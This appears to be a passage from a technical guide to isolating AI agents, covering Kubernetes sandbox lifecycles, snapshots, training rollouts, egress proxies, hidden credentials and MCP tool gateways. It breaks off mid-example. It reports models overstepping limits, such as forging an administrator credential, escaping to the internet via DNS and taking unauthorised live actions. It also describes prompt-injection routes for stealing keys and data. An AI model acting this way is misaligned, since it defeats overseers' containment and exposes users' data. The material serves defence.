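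The most cautious response is not to run such models with tools until there is better evidence that they are safe. OpenAI did this temporarily after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code and then reviewed the workloads individually. After another incident, it paused for 11 days, until 1 October, the training, evaluation and other runs in which its strongest models used tools, according to Huxiu.

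OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that second pause, proposes a more lasting condition: developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI models are harder to analyse this rigorously.

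A pause removes the immediate danger, but it is expensive and leaves some questions unanswered. OpenAI reported great costs and delays from its security work. Some of the evidence needed to end a pause comes from running capable agents with tools, as OpenAI did when it tested its containment, and a complete ban would rule out those tests.

The three responses suit different levels of risk. For the sales manager's agent, a well-maintained microVM and narrow credentials are probably enough, since the most likely serious harm is misuse of a service the agent is allowed to use. A model with strong hacking abilities and its usual safeguards switched off needs independent layers as well, and shouldn't have tools until those layers are ready. OpenAI's August rules roughly followed this pattern. They required the strictest protections for its Astra models and for cybersecurity work, and many workloads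 that didn't yet meet the standard stayed paused.

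## Creating, pausing and restoring sandboxes

A busy service that follows Trail of Bits' advice to use a clean environment each time has to create and destroy sandboxes constantly. Each sandbox takes time to start, occupies memory while the agent waits for the model or the user, and may hold private files after the user has left. Agent Sandbox, an open-source extension to Kubernetes, manages this life cycle. According to its *Overview*, it leaves isolation to software such as gVisor or Kata Containers.

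### One session on Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a machine and a network address. Agent Sandbox adds four kinds of record to Kubernetes. A program called a controller creates or deletes pods to match these records.

| Record | Who usually creates it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxTemplate | An administrator | Describes the software, limits and storage of a type of sandbox |
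| SandboxWarmPool | An administrator | Keeps a number of unused sandboxes ready |
| SandboxClaim | The program that starts a session | Takes one sandbox from a pool |
| Sandbox | The controller, or a developer who needs only one | Represents one pod with a fixed network name and optional storage |

For the sales manager's agent, an administrator could write the first two records below, and the company's software would create a new claim for each session. The records omit the version lines.

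```yaml
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata: {name: sales-analysis}
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      containers:
      - name: agent
        image: registry.example.com/sales-tools:4.2
        resources:
          limits: {cpu: "2", memory: 4Gi}
        volumeMounts:
        - {name: work, mountPath: /work}
  volumeClaimTemplates:
  - metadata: {name: work}
    spec:
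      accessModes: [ReadWriteOnce]
      resources: {requests: {storage: 10Gi}}
---
kind: SandboxWarmPool
metadata: {name: sales-pool}
spec:
  replicas: 80
  sandboxTemplateRef: {name: sales-analysis}
---
kind: SandboxClaim
metadata: {name: session-814}
spec:
  warmPoolRef: {name: sales-pool}
  lifecycle:
    shutdownTime: "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
    shutdownPolicy: Delete
```

The image is a packaged file system containing the software that the agent starts with. The limits stop one agent from taking resources that others on the same machine need. A program that tries to use more than two processors runs more slowly, but if it exceeds four gibibytes of memory, the kernel can kill it. Memory often determines how many sandboxes fit on a machine, especially when agents use web browsers. Agent Sandbox tested browser sandboxes on a machine with 30 GB of memory, and they became unstable at 130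 pods or more. Moving idle memory to a fast local disk allowed 200 to run.

When the session starts, the controller assigns a ready sandbox to the claim and starts preparing a replacement for the pool. The harness can then copy in the user's files. According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, a claim that adds its own environment variables or storage can't use a ready sandbox, because Kubernetes has to set these before the pod starts. Templates reject such claims by default. The controller withholds the token a pod normally uses to contact the Kubernetes control plane.

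To pause the sandbox, an operator or program sets its mode to `Suspended`. The controller ends the pod but keeps the sandbox's record and storage. When the sandbox resumes, the controller creates a new pod and reattaches the storage. In this example, everything in `/work` survives, but running programs and any packages the agent installed outside it are lost. The Kubernetes project promises in its announcement that idle agents can "resume exactly where they left off", which is true only if the developer also saves the memory and the files outside `/work`.

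The new pod uses the sandbox's current settings, so configuration changes made during the pause take effect when the sandbox resumes. A paused sandbox may also resume automatically when someone connects. Agent Sandbox's *Documentation* lists this as an existing feature, but the *Overview* lists it as a project goal, so developers may want to test it before relying on it.

The harness has to copy the finished spreadsheet out before the session ends, because the controller deletes the claim, the sandbox and the sandbox's storage at the shutdown time. If a developer creates a Sandbox directly, by default the pod ends at that time, but the record and its storage remain until someone deletes the record. If nobody sets a shutdown time, the sandbox never expires.

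### What to remove between users

Deleting the user's working folder isn't enough to make a sandbox safe for someone else. An agent could have left a program running, changed a software package or added a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone uses the Git version-control system.

| What may remain | Risk to the next user | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Files in working and temporary folders | The next agent reads private data or a prompt injection | Delete the storage and attach an empty volume |
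| Processes and memory | A leftover program watches or changes the next user's work | End the sandbox and start another |
| Packages, settings and hooks | The next agent runs altered code | Rebuild from the original image |
| Credentials and login sessions | The next agent acts as the previous user | Revoke them and issue new ones |
| Snapshots and writable caches | A restored sandbox brings back the previous user's data | Separate them by user and delete them on schedule |

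The simplest safe policy is to use each sandbox for only one user. Agent Sandbox's pools suit this policy because a sandbox leaves the pool when a session claims it, and the controller adds a new one to replace it.

### Cold starts and warm pools

A cold start means creating a sandbox from scratch after a request arrives. Starting a new pod adds about a second, according to the Kubernetes project, but getting the software ready can take much longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a sandbox that needed three Python packages and had none of its image stored on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages and 2.1 seconds to start the container and import them.

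Starting a sandbox only when the agent needs one avoids some of these waits. Warm pools, cached images and snapshots shorten the rest.

A warm pool starts sandboxes before requests arrive, so that requests don't have to wait for them to start. Its minimum size is the request rate multiplied by the start time. If 20 requests arrive each second and a sandbox takes 3 seconds to start, 20 × 3 = 60 sandboxes must be starting at any moment to keep up. With a 17.4-second start time, the figure would be 348.

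Sixty sandboxes are enough only if requests arrive evenly. Suppose requests arrive at random but still average 20 a second, and the controller starts a replacement after each claim. A pool of 60, counting both ready and unfinished sandboxes, would leave about half of the requests waiting. A pool of 80 would reduce that to about 1%. The `replicas` setting includes both kinds, so the example sets it to 80. These 80 sandboxes would reserve 320 gibibytes of memory before anyone used them.

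Royal and Hockin (2026) report in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that Google's hosted version can assign 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. If each sandbox took 3 seconds to start, sustaining that rate would require preparing 900 at a time. Google keeps some reserve capacity as suspended virtual machines, which can refill the pool at a lower cost than machines that run all the time.

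Refilling a pool can delay users' urgent claims, because these claims and the creation of new sandboxes both go through the Kubernetes control plane. Agent Sandbox has optional settings that reserve capacity for these claims.

Ready sandboxes can also be out of date. If an administrator changes the template to fix a security flaw, Agent Sandbox by default leaves the unused sandboxes in the pool unchanged, so the next 80 users could receive the old software. The `Recreate` setting replaces unused sandboxes immediately, though the pool may run short while it refills. Neither setting replaces a sandbox that a session has already claimed.

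### Cached images and learned snapshots

Container images consist of layers, so a machine that already has the operating-system layer for one image can reuse it for another. Operators can download common layers in advance and send similar tasks to the same machines. They can also use lazy loading, which starts the container before the whole image has arrived and fetches files as programs open them. Programs often need only a small part of the image. In DSec, a sandbox system, containers read 4.2–13.3% of their image data. However, lazy loading can move part of the delay to the agent's first commands.

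Even when the whole image is on the machine, Python has to load each package into memory. In tests by Sivaraman and colleagues, importing pandas, PyTorch or NLTK from disk took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds. Compiling the packages ahead of time reduced this to 1.00–2.80 seconds. Restoring a memory snapshot saved after the import took 0.29–0.42 seconds.

A snapshot helps most if it contains the packages that the code needs, and these are hard to predict. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that agents imported new packages after their first step in 30.8% of them. Including every popular package in one snapshot would make it large and slow to restore. On their server, the time to get a script ready was roughly:

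```
start-up time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × snapshot size in MB
                + time to import any missing packages
```

A 100 MB snapshot therefore takes about 0.6 seconds to restore, and a 1,000 MB snapshot about 3.4 seconds, even if the script uses only one of the snapshot's packages.

Their system, Readie, instead keeps a set of small snapshots. In one example, a 32 MB snapshot with four common data-science packages serves five scripts. Three need nothing else, and the other two each import one more package, which takes 0.3 and 0.7 seconds. Separate snapshots for all five would take up 162 MB.

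To choose its set of snapshots, Readie analyses 15,299 existing scripts. It repeatedly adds the snapshot that would save the most total start-up time, until the storage budget runs out or no addition helps. When a new script arrives, Readie finds the packages it imports, estimates the start-up time from each snapshot and restores the fastest option in a gVisor container.

The main test used 1,535 new scripts of the same kinds, with 15 GB of storage for each method:

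| Method | Total start-up time | Total time including running the code |
|---|---|---|
| Install packages for each script | 7.31 hours | 9.85 hours |
| One large image | 2.07 hours | 4.73 hours |
| One snapshot for each combination of packages | 0.98 hours | 3.88 hours |
| Readie, with 33 snapshots | 0.33 hours | 2.96 hours |

Readie made start-up 3–22 times faster, but the whole job only 1.3–3.3 times faster, because running the code also takes time. It started faster than individual snapshots because its whole set fit on the machine. The individual snapshots needed 279 GB, so most had to be fetched from slower remote storage. When Sivaraman and colleagues gave both methods enough local storage, they started almost equally fast.

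Readie was less effective on code that differed from its training scripts. Average start-up time rose from 0.77 to 1.86 seconds, and the slowest 5% of scripts took at least 7.07 seconds to start, up from 1.57, but Readie still beat the alternatives. The tests covered data science in Python, where large packages are common, so agents that do other work may gain less.

Preloading a package can also change how a script behaves, even if the script never imports that package, because some packages modify others when Python imports them. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving such packages out of the snapshots and importing them only when a script needs them.

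Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* describes a similar use of snapshots on Google's service, where every new member of a warm pool can start from a saved sandbox called a "golden" snapshot. Each copy contains everything in the original's memory, including any password or random-number seed. Developers should therefore take the snapshot before adding secrets, and have each copy generate its own random values.

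### Restoring files and processes together

Snapshots also let an agent return to an earlier point in its own work, provided they restore files and running processes together. Suppose a Python program has loaded a file of 10,000 sales records and noted which rows contain errors. The agent then deletes 1,000 duplicate rows, and the program updates its notes to match. If the agent later restores only the file or only the process, the notes will point to the wrong rows, and the next correction could change the wrong sale without raising an error.

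Many coding agents restore files with Git, which doesn't save running programs. Rerunning every earlier command can rebuild the missing state, but this gets slower as the task gets longer. On Google's service, Agent Sandbox can save the files and memory of a gVisor sandbox together before suspending it. A virtual-machine snapshot can also save both if it includes the disk.

These methods are fast enough for a pause between a user's messages but slow down an agent that backtracks often. In tree search, for example, an agent tries several possible next steps, tests the results and returns to the most promising point. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured how much changed at each step when an agent used tree search to repair software. On average, the changes affected 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their system, DeltaBox, therefore saves only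 the changes:

1. The agent finishes an action and asks the model for the next one. At this point no command is running and no file is half-written.
2. DeltaBox makes the current top layer of the file system read-only and puts an empty layer over it. Any later change goes into the new layer, so the saved files stay as they were.
3. DeltaBox forks the agent's process, which means making a second process that shares the first one's memory. The system copies a block of memory only when one of the two changes it. DeltaBox freezes the second process as a template and writes a backup to disk in the background.
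4. To go back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches to the saved file layers and forks the frozen template. The new process continues only when both its files and its memory are in place.

A separate process holds the connection to the model, so the model can keep working on its reply during a save.

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| CubeSandbox, using virtual machines | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
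| E2B, using virtual machines | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms, or 9.29 ms from the disk backup |

DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds don't delay the agent, because it is waiting for the model anyway. In the tree-search tests, saving and restoring took 39–51% of total time with the other systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox. An agent that works straight through a task and backtracks once would finish only about a second sooner with DeltaBox.

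DeltaBox achieves some of this speed through weaker isolation. CubeSandbox and E2B usually give each branch of the search its own virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox runs the branches as separate processes in one virtual machine with a shared kernel. This is reasonable for several attempts at one user's task, but it would be a poor way to separate users, because an agent that took over the kernel could reach every branch.

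DeltaBox's snapshots also omit some things, including files outside the task folder that it manages. The fastest restore works only if the agent's process has a single thread and no child processes when it is saved. Otherwise, DeltaBox uses the disk backup. The frozen templates also take up memory, and without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. To reduce this, DeltaBox can discard templates that the search no longer needs and skip saving after commands that only read files.

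### Effects that a restore can't undo

A restore changes only what the snapshot covers. If the agent has emailed sales figures to a customer, restoring yesterday's sandbox doesn't recall the email. Dong and colleagues point out that undoing remote changes requires cooperation from the remote service, for instance through a database transaction that can still be cancelled or a second action that compensates for the first. Another option is to hold outgoing actions until the agent has settled on one branch.

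If the harness runs inside the sandbox, restoring a snapshot from before it paid an invoice erases its record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. A restore must therefore not roll back the session log or the request keys. The harness should also give the model a record of what has already happened. Actions that can't be reliably undone should require approval beforehand.

### Starting thousands of sandboxes for training

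Reinforcement learning creates the most demand for identical sandboxes because the model attempts the same task many times. Each attempt, called a rollout, must start from the same state. If one rollout leaves a repaired file behind, the model can pass the next one without doing the work and still be rewarded.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) reports that the company Reflection ran more than 100 million rollouts in about four weeks, an average of roughly 41 a second. Not all of them needed a sandbox. If they had, and each had lasted ten minutes, about 25,000 sandboxes would have been running at once.

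Reflection needed sandboxes faster than one Kubernetes control plane could create them, so it spread them over more than 20 clusters in four regions and two clouds. A gateway sends repeated attempts at a task to the same clusters where possible, because those clusters may already have the image. If the preferred cluster is too full or unhealthy, the gateway tries another. Once a sandbox exists, its commands go directly to its cluster so that the gateway doesn't become a bottleneck.

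The tasks also needed many different images. Reflection gave outside suppliers a common set of base layers, stored popular ones on each machine in advance and loaded the rest as needed. For tasks with several containers, it shared the machine's stored images with the sandboxes, so short-lived sandboxes didn't have to download their own copies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no sandbox start-up times or cache hit rates, so the benefit of each measure is unknown.

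*InfiX-V1* (InfiX AI, 2026) describes a smaller service that created over 100,000 sandboxes for training and evaluation. It runs each task in an E2B microVM and creates and removes sandboxes in batches as demand changes. The service can also pause rollouts during training, because a few slow ones in a batch can delay the next update to the model. It suspends them between actions, saves the agent and sandbox, and stops the task's clock. After the update, the rollouts resume with their remaining time. A single rollout can therefore contain actions from two versions of the model, which the training software has to allow for.

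In evaluation, a benchmark may have hundreds of tasks that each use a different image once, so downloading takes most of the time and the images may not all fit on disk. Agent Sandbox provides software that prepares the next group of images while the current tasks run. In training, many rollouts share one image, and the main problem is having enough sandboxes ready. By default, the software divides a fixed number of simultaneous tasks among the images. In an example with 100 tasks, 8 images and 32 tasks running at a time, this requires 32 ready sandboxes, compared with 92 under a simpler rule based on the number of tasks.

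Forking avoids most of the copying. DeltaBox can start 64 rollouts from one frozen process, taking 0.55–5.1 milliseconds for each. Dong and colleagues found the complete start to be 10.4–24.7 times faster than with CubeSandbox or E2B. However, the copies share a kernel, which matters if the model being trained might attack its environment or cooperate with other copies of itself.

A trainer can also clean and reuse a sandbox. Agent Sandbox's experimental method restores the code from Git, ends leftover processes, empties the temporary folder and checks that the code matches the original. If anything differs, it discards the sandbox. In a test with 50 problems and 40 attempts at each, reuse cut the total time from 944 to 416 seconds and the number of sandboxes claimed from 1,987 to 81.

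The attempts in that test did no work, so the result measures the overhead saved but not how well the cleaning works after a real agent has made changes. By default, the method doesn't check installed packages or Git hooks. Agent Sandbox recommends first running the same task twice in one reused sandbox and checking that the outputs are identical. This can reveal accidental leftovers, but a model that deliberately hid something for a later attempt could pass the check.

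## Network access and credentials

Using a new sandbox for every task keeps one user's data away from the next user, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending the current user's data to an outsider. Suppose the sales manager's agent runs in a well-maintained microVM with open internet access, and the key to the sales API is in an environment variable, a named value that programs in the sandbox can read. A prompt injection in a product description then only has to make the agent run one command that reads the key and posts it to the attacker's website. The attacker doesn't need a bug in the kernel or the hypervisor. They can then use the key to query the sales API from their own computer, where the sandbox's rules don't apply, even after the administrator has deleted the sandbox.

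In the first version of Managed Agents, Claude's code ran next to the session's credentials. Anthropic notes that an attacker who obtained those credentials could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work. An agent can also misuse a stored key without an attacker's involvement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a test run in which an OpenAI model found signing-key material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

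Restricting only an agent's network access or only its credentials still lets information leak. An agent with open internet access can send out private data, such as sales figures, without holding a key. Blocking internet access doesn't stop an agent from copying a key it holds into its answer. Most hosted services therefore offer controls for both.

### The path of an outgoing request

When the agent runs `pip install pandas` to add a Python package, the request goes to the sandbox's egress proxy, a server through which all outgoing traffic must pass.

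1. The installer, pip, knows the name `pypi.org` and needs a numerical address for it. An ordinary computer would ask a DNS server, which translates names into addresses. Unrestricted lookups can leak data, because a program can put a secret into the name it asks about, and the query may travel to a server that an attacker runs. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, provides the lookups itself and doesn't let a container's settings override them. In September 2026, an OpenAI model got online through a badly configured DNS server, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*.

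2. The request has to reach the proxy. Programs often find a proxy's address in environment variables, which the agent can delete, so a firewall has to block every other route. The security company Pluto Security tested this in Claude Managed Agents by removing the variables and trying to connect directly to public addresses and to the internal address where cloud machines obtain credentials. Every attempt failed.

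3. The proxy identifies the session. In Managed Agents, each request carries a signed token for this purpose. Pluto Security found that any program in the sandbox can read the token, which contains details of the customer's organisation and the full list of permitted hosts. A compromised agent can therefore look up where it is able to send data.

4. The proxy compares the destination with an allowlist, a list of permitted hosts. An entry for `example.com` usually doesn't cover `api.example.com`, and OpenAI requires a separate entry for any site that a permitted host redirects to. With only `pypi.org` on the list, this installation would fail, because pip downloads the package itself from `files.pythonhosted.org`. OpenShell's rules also match the program, so a policy can let pip alone contact PyPI, as in an example from NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces per-binary network access*.

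5. The proxy inspects the request. As in OpenShell, it decrypts the traffic first. The platform makes this possible by having the sandbox trust the proxy's own certificate, so programs that accept only the real service's certificate stop working.

6. The proxy logs the request. OpenAI's *Shell*, a guide for developers, recommends recording both the hosts that an agent asks for and the destinations it actually reaches, and reviewing the records for unexpected changes.

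7. PyPI's reply returns through the proxy to pip, which then requests the package itself in the same way.

The proxy may allow more hosts than the administrator listed. Pluto Security found that Managed Agents added six hosts to the customer's list, including `sentry.io` and a staging server, even in its limited networking mode. The company considers some additions normal, since the sandbox has to communicate with Anthropic's systems. An administrator who needs to know every possible destination has to check the list the proxy enforces.

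### Four levels of network access

| Network access | What it costs in usefulness | How data can still leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can't download software, call outside services or look up current information | In the agent's answers and output files |
| Allowlist | Tasks fail when they need a site that nobody listed | Through any listed site that accepts data |
| Open access with monitoring | Almost nothing, though someone has to handle the alerts | Through any site, until the monitor stops the agent |
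| Offline copy of the web | Pages may be old or missing, and the agent can't log in, submit forms or buy anything | In answers and files, and through any outside links the environment still needs |

Default network access varies, even within one company. Containers for OpenAI's shell tool start without network access. To enable it, an administrator sets an allowlist for the whole organisation, and the developer chooses hosts from that list for each request. Hosted sandboxes in OpenAI's newer Agents API have open network access unless the developer restricts it. Claude Managed Agents also allows full access by default, according to hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*.

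Working without a network suits tasks whose inputs are known beforehand, such as adding up the figures in a spreadsheet. The developer has to install the necessary software before the agent starts. If that is impractical, developers may be tempted to make an exception for packages. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let models in some sandboxes with the internet disabled reach Artifactory, a service for storing and distributing software packages. A sandbox with this exception isn't fully offline, because a package store that many sandboxes share is the kind of channel that Green warned about.

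An allowlist works well for a routine job like producing a quarterly sales report, which needs the same few services each time. It is frustrating for open-ended research, because nobody can list the useful websites in advance. Administrators may respond by adding broad patterns such as `*.googleapis.com`, which permits every host under that domain.

Open access avoids those failures, but monitoring may detect a problem only after the agent has sent data or changed someone else's system. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its usual cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The incident is therefore better evidence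 of the danger of open access in testing than of how often the released model would misbehave.

In October 2026, OpenAI responded to its own incidents by announcing that its most advanced models would browse and search saved web pages during training instead of the live web. A model can still practise finding and comparing sources, but it can't change a website or send a message to the site's owner. Its search queries don't go to an outside company, as WebGPT's did. A saved page can still contain a prompt injection, although an agent that obeys it has fewer ways to do damage.

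OpenAI based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and intends to keep the rule until it has better safeguards. Constantin adds that full isolation isn't yet possible, because OpenAI's tests need some outside connections to run and be observed. Each connection needs the same protection as any other way out. Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, when it removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations.

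The case for keeping agents offline is strongest in research. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, unlike the models its customers use. A customer's agent may also have to book a real flight or update a real database, which it can't do with a saved copy of the web. For work that only involves reading, ChatGPT already has a setting that lets eligible workspaces search OpenAI's stored pages without a live web search for each request, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

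### Using a key without seeing it

OpenShell's supervisor kept the real sales key out of the sandbox by inserting it into approved requests. OpenAI documents the settings for a similar method, using GitHub, the code-hosting service, as its example. The developer first stores a GitHub token in a vault, a protected store outside the sandbox, along with a variable name and the host that may receive the token:

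```
In the vault:
  secret_name    GITHUB_TOKEN
  secret_value   (the real token)
  allowed_hosts  api.github.com

In the sandbox:
  GITHUB_TOKEN   (a placeholder)
```

The agent can then use the variable in an ordinary command:

```
curl https://api.github.com/user \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN"
```

The shell puts the placeholder in the request's `Authorization` header, where GitHub reads the token. Because the request is going to `api.github.com`, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. GitHub returns the account's details. If the agent prints `GITHUB_TOKEN`, it gets only the placeholder, so an attacker who persuades the agent to reveal the variable learns nothing useful.

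In OpenAI's design, the sandbox's `allowed_domains` setting lists the hosts the agent can contact, and the credential's `allowed_hosts` setting lists which of those hosts can receive the token. If the agent also needs PyPI, the developer adds PyPI's hosts only to `allowed_domains`. An agent that tried to send the token to PyPI could then send only a placeholder.

OpenAI's Responses API has a similar feature called `domain_secrets`, which ties each secret to one domain. Xu and colleagues call the method domain-scoped secret injection. LangChain's proxy doesn't require a placeholder in the sandbox, because it adds the whole authentication header to matching requests. Docker's secret store can hold a reference to an entry in a password manager such as 1Password, and the host looks up the real value.

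### Where placeholders fail

A placeholder works only if the program sends it unchanged. Some services, including many of Amazon's, require the program to sign requests with the secret key, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. For signed requests, OpenAI advises developers to keep the key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation. Some programs also check a key's format when they start and may reject the placeholder.

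The proxy also needs a rule for where in a request it may insert the secret. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends inserting it only in the header if the service reads its key there, because the body often includes text that the agent is working with. For example, a prompt injection could make an agent write the placeholder into a shared Notion page. If the proxy replaced placeholders in the body, it would publish the real key on that page. Anthropic's service defaults to the riskier option of allowing replacement in both the header and the body, unless the developer sets a location.

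Anthropic's proxy replaces secrets only in outgoing requests, so it does not hide secrets in replies. If the agent logs in with a stored key and the service returns a temporary session token, that token enters the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic therefore advises developers to carry out such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. The original key can also reach the sandbox if a service repeats requests in its replies. OpenAI's demonstration of `domain_secrets` sends a dummy secret to httpbin.org, a testing site that returns the headers it receives.

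### Anthropic's two patterns

Managed Agents keeps credentials away from Claude's code in two ways. The first is to attach a credential to a particular resource during set-up. For a Git repository, the service uses its access token to copy the code into the new sandbox, then adds the token to the local Git remote, which defines where Git sends and fetches changes. The agent can then run `git push` and `git pull` without handling the token.

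Git can store a token in the remote's address, where anyone who runs `git remote -v` can read it. Anthropic requires that tokens be unreachable from the sandbox, which rules out this method, but it doesn't explain where its own setup keeps them. A developer who copies the design could point the remote at a proxy that adds the token.

The second pattern, for tools that the agent calls through MCP, keeps credentials in a vault. Many of these tools use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Claude calls these tools through a dedicated proxy, which receives a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses this token to find the right credentials in the vault and then contacts the outside service. The harness never receives the credentials either, so an attacker who took over the harness couldn't copy them from its memory.

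The Git pattern is convenient because familiar commands keep working, but it covers only the repositories in the task. The vault pattern covers many more services and gives the operator one place to check each call. However, someone who broke into the vault or its proxy could reach many users' accounts.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

Hiding a token prevents theft, and narrowing its scope limits what the agent can do with it, following the principle of least privilege. Anthropic's example credential for the messaging service Slack has the scope `channels:read chat:write`, which lets the agent look up channels and post messages but not, for example, delete a channel.

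Anthropic doesn't want to rely on scope alone, because choosing a narrow scope means assuming what Claude can't do with it, and Claude keeps improving. A more capable model might find a use for a limited token that the administrator hadn't considered, such as creating a more powerful one. To guard against this on connections to Google Cloud, Anthropic's proxy can refuse requests that create new credentials, produce signatures or change access policies, even if Google's permissions would allow them. The block also covers whole services, including Cloud Build and Cloud Scheduler. If an agent needs one of them, the administrator has to turn the block off for that connection and rely on Google's permissions.

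A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. With OAuth, an access token can expire soon after it is issued, and a refresh token is used to get the next one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic can refresh the token outside the sandbox, so the agent can continue a long task without holding a long-lived credential. If the refresh fails because the user has withdrawn permission, the agent loses access to that service until the user grants it again.

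When a developer replaces a compromised key on Anthropic's platform, running sessions pick up the new value without a restart. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says this happens on the next call, although the company's documentation describes only periodic updates. On OpenAI's platform, an existing sandbox keeps the old environment credential, so the developer has to start a new session. OpenAI also warns that deleting a key from the vault neither cancels it at the outside service nor stops a running session. After a leak, the developer therefore has to revoke the key at the service that issued it, such as GitHub or Slack.

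### Whose account the agent uses

An outside service generally treats a request as coming from whoever owns the credential. If the agent uses a sales manager's login, it can see everything that login permits, and the service's records may not distinguish the agent's changes from the manager's. A separate account for the agent makes its actions easier to identify, and an administrator can disable that account without locking the manager out.

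Anthropic uses both arrangements in Claude Tag, a product in public beta available through Slack. Claude acts under the organisation's identity in a channel, and runs on the user's own Claude account in a private conversation. With a shared identity, a junior employee in the channel could ask the agent for files that only the agent's account can open. Preventing this requires rules about whose authority the agent may use for each request.

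Developers who serve many customers need to keep each customer's accounts separate. Anthropic recommends a vault for each end user, which the developer's program attaches when it starts that user's session. If the program attaches two vaults with credentials for the same MCP server, Anthropic's service uses the first match, so an agent working for Bob could post as Alice, and the mistake can be hard to notice. OpenAI lets the developer name the credential to use when several match. In Anthropic's sessions with several agents, every agent can use the credentials, so a helper agent that only needs to read a document may also have access to the user's email.

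### Harm through permitted requests

An approved destination can still receive data it shouldn't. OpenAI advises developers to list only trusted domains that attackers can't use to collect data, but many useful services are open to the public. An agent that downloads code from GitHub may also be able to upload a private file there. Cloud storage has the same problem because one host can serve every customer. If an administrator permits `storage.googleapis.com`, the agent can reach any project that accepts its identity, including one outside the company.

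Narrower limits reduce this risk. On Amazon S3, an administrator can permit the address of a single company-owned bucket instead of the shared host. On Google Cloud, an administrator can limit which resources an identity may access. Neither limit helps if people who shouldn't see the data can view the permitted location.

A key hidden from the agent can still authorise a harmful request, just as Airlock's protected email password could still be used to send the sales figures to a competitor. If the sales agent may update prices and a prompt injection makes it set them all to one euro, the proxy inserts the real key as usual. To catch this, some component has to check what the request would do, including whether the new price makes sense.

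## The tool gateway

A tool gateway is a service that receives tool calls meant for systems outside the sandbox, checks them and forwards them. If the sales agent can change prices only through a tool named `update_price`, the gateway receives the product and the new price as labelled values, and it can refuse an implausible price, such as one euro. An egress proxy can't easily make this check, because every service formats its web requests differently.

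A single gateway for email, databases, payments and other services also saves work. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) points out that without one, each agent has to keep track of server addresses, manage separate credentials and adapt to every server change. A company with 20 agents and 30 services could have 600 connections to maintain, compared with 50 with a gateway. The gateway also lets the company apply one spending limit to all its agents.

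### Tools and authorisation in MCP

Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for reading a calendar. A client in the harness requests a list of the server's tools and calls them. A gateway acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the servers behind it.

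In the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page requires each tool to have a name and an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the inputs it accepts. The definition also includes a description that helps the model decide when to use the tool. The price tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "update_price",
  "description": "Change the price of one product, in euros",
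  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "product": {"type": "string"},
      "price": {"type": "number", "minimum": 5}
    },
    "required": ["product", "price"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) stresses that these labels are only hints, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. A gateway's administrator should therefore classify the tools independently.

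Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server that the harness starts on the same machine reads its credentials from its environment. For servers reached over the web, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) page builds on OAuth. A server rejects a request that has no token and points the client to where it can get one. The user approves the access in a browser, and the client receives a token for that server. If a later call needs a wider scope, the server's response identifies the missing scope, and the client can prompt the user to approve it.

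Each server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and it must not forward the token it receives to the service behind it. A gateway therefore needs one token from the agent and a different one for each service. Without these rules, a malicious server could take a token that a user gave it and use it elsewhere.

### One call through the gateway

Suppose a prompt injection makes the sales agent call a tool to set the price of a desk lamp to one euro. The gateway first uses the access token to identify the call's session and user. MCP itself no longer has sessions, because the July version made every request self-contained. Requests usually include the client's name too, but the gateway shouldn't rely on it because the client supplies it.

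Next, the gateway looks up `update_price` in its registry, a list of approved tools with the exact version and address of each. If the tool isn't there, the gateway blocks the call. *Prompts Don't Protect (2026)* describes a gateway that leaves tools out of the list if the agent's role doesn't permit them, then checks permission again when the agent calls a tool. The second check matters because a model can invent a tool's name or copy one from a prompt injection.

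The gateway then compares the arguments with the registered schema. Here are the call and the reply, without their identifiers and version fields:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_price",
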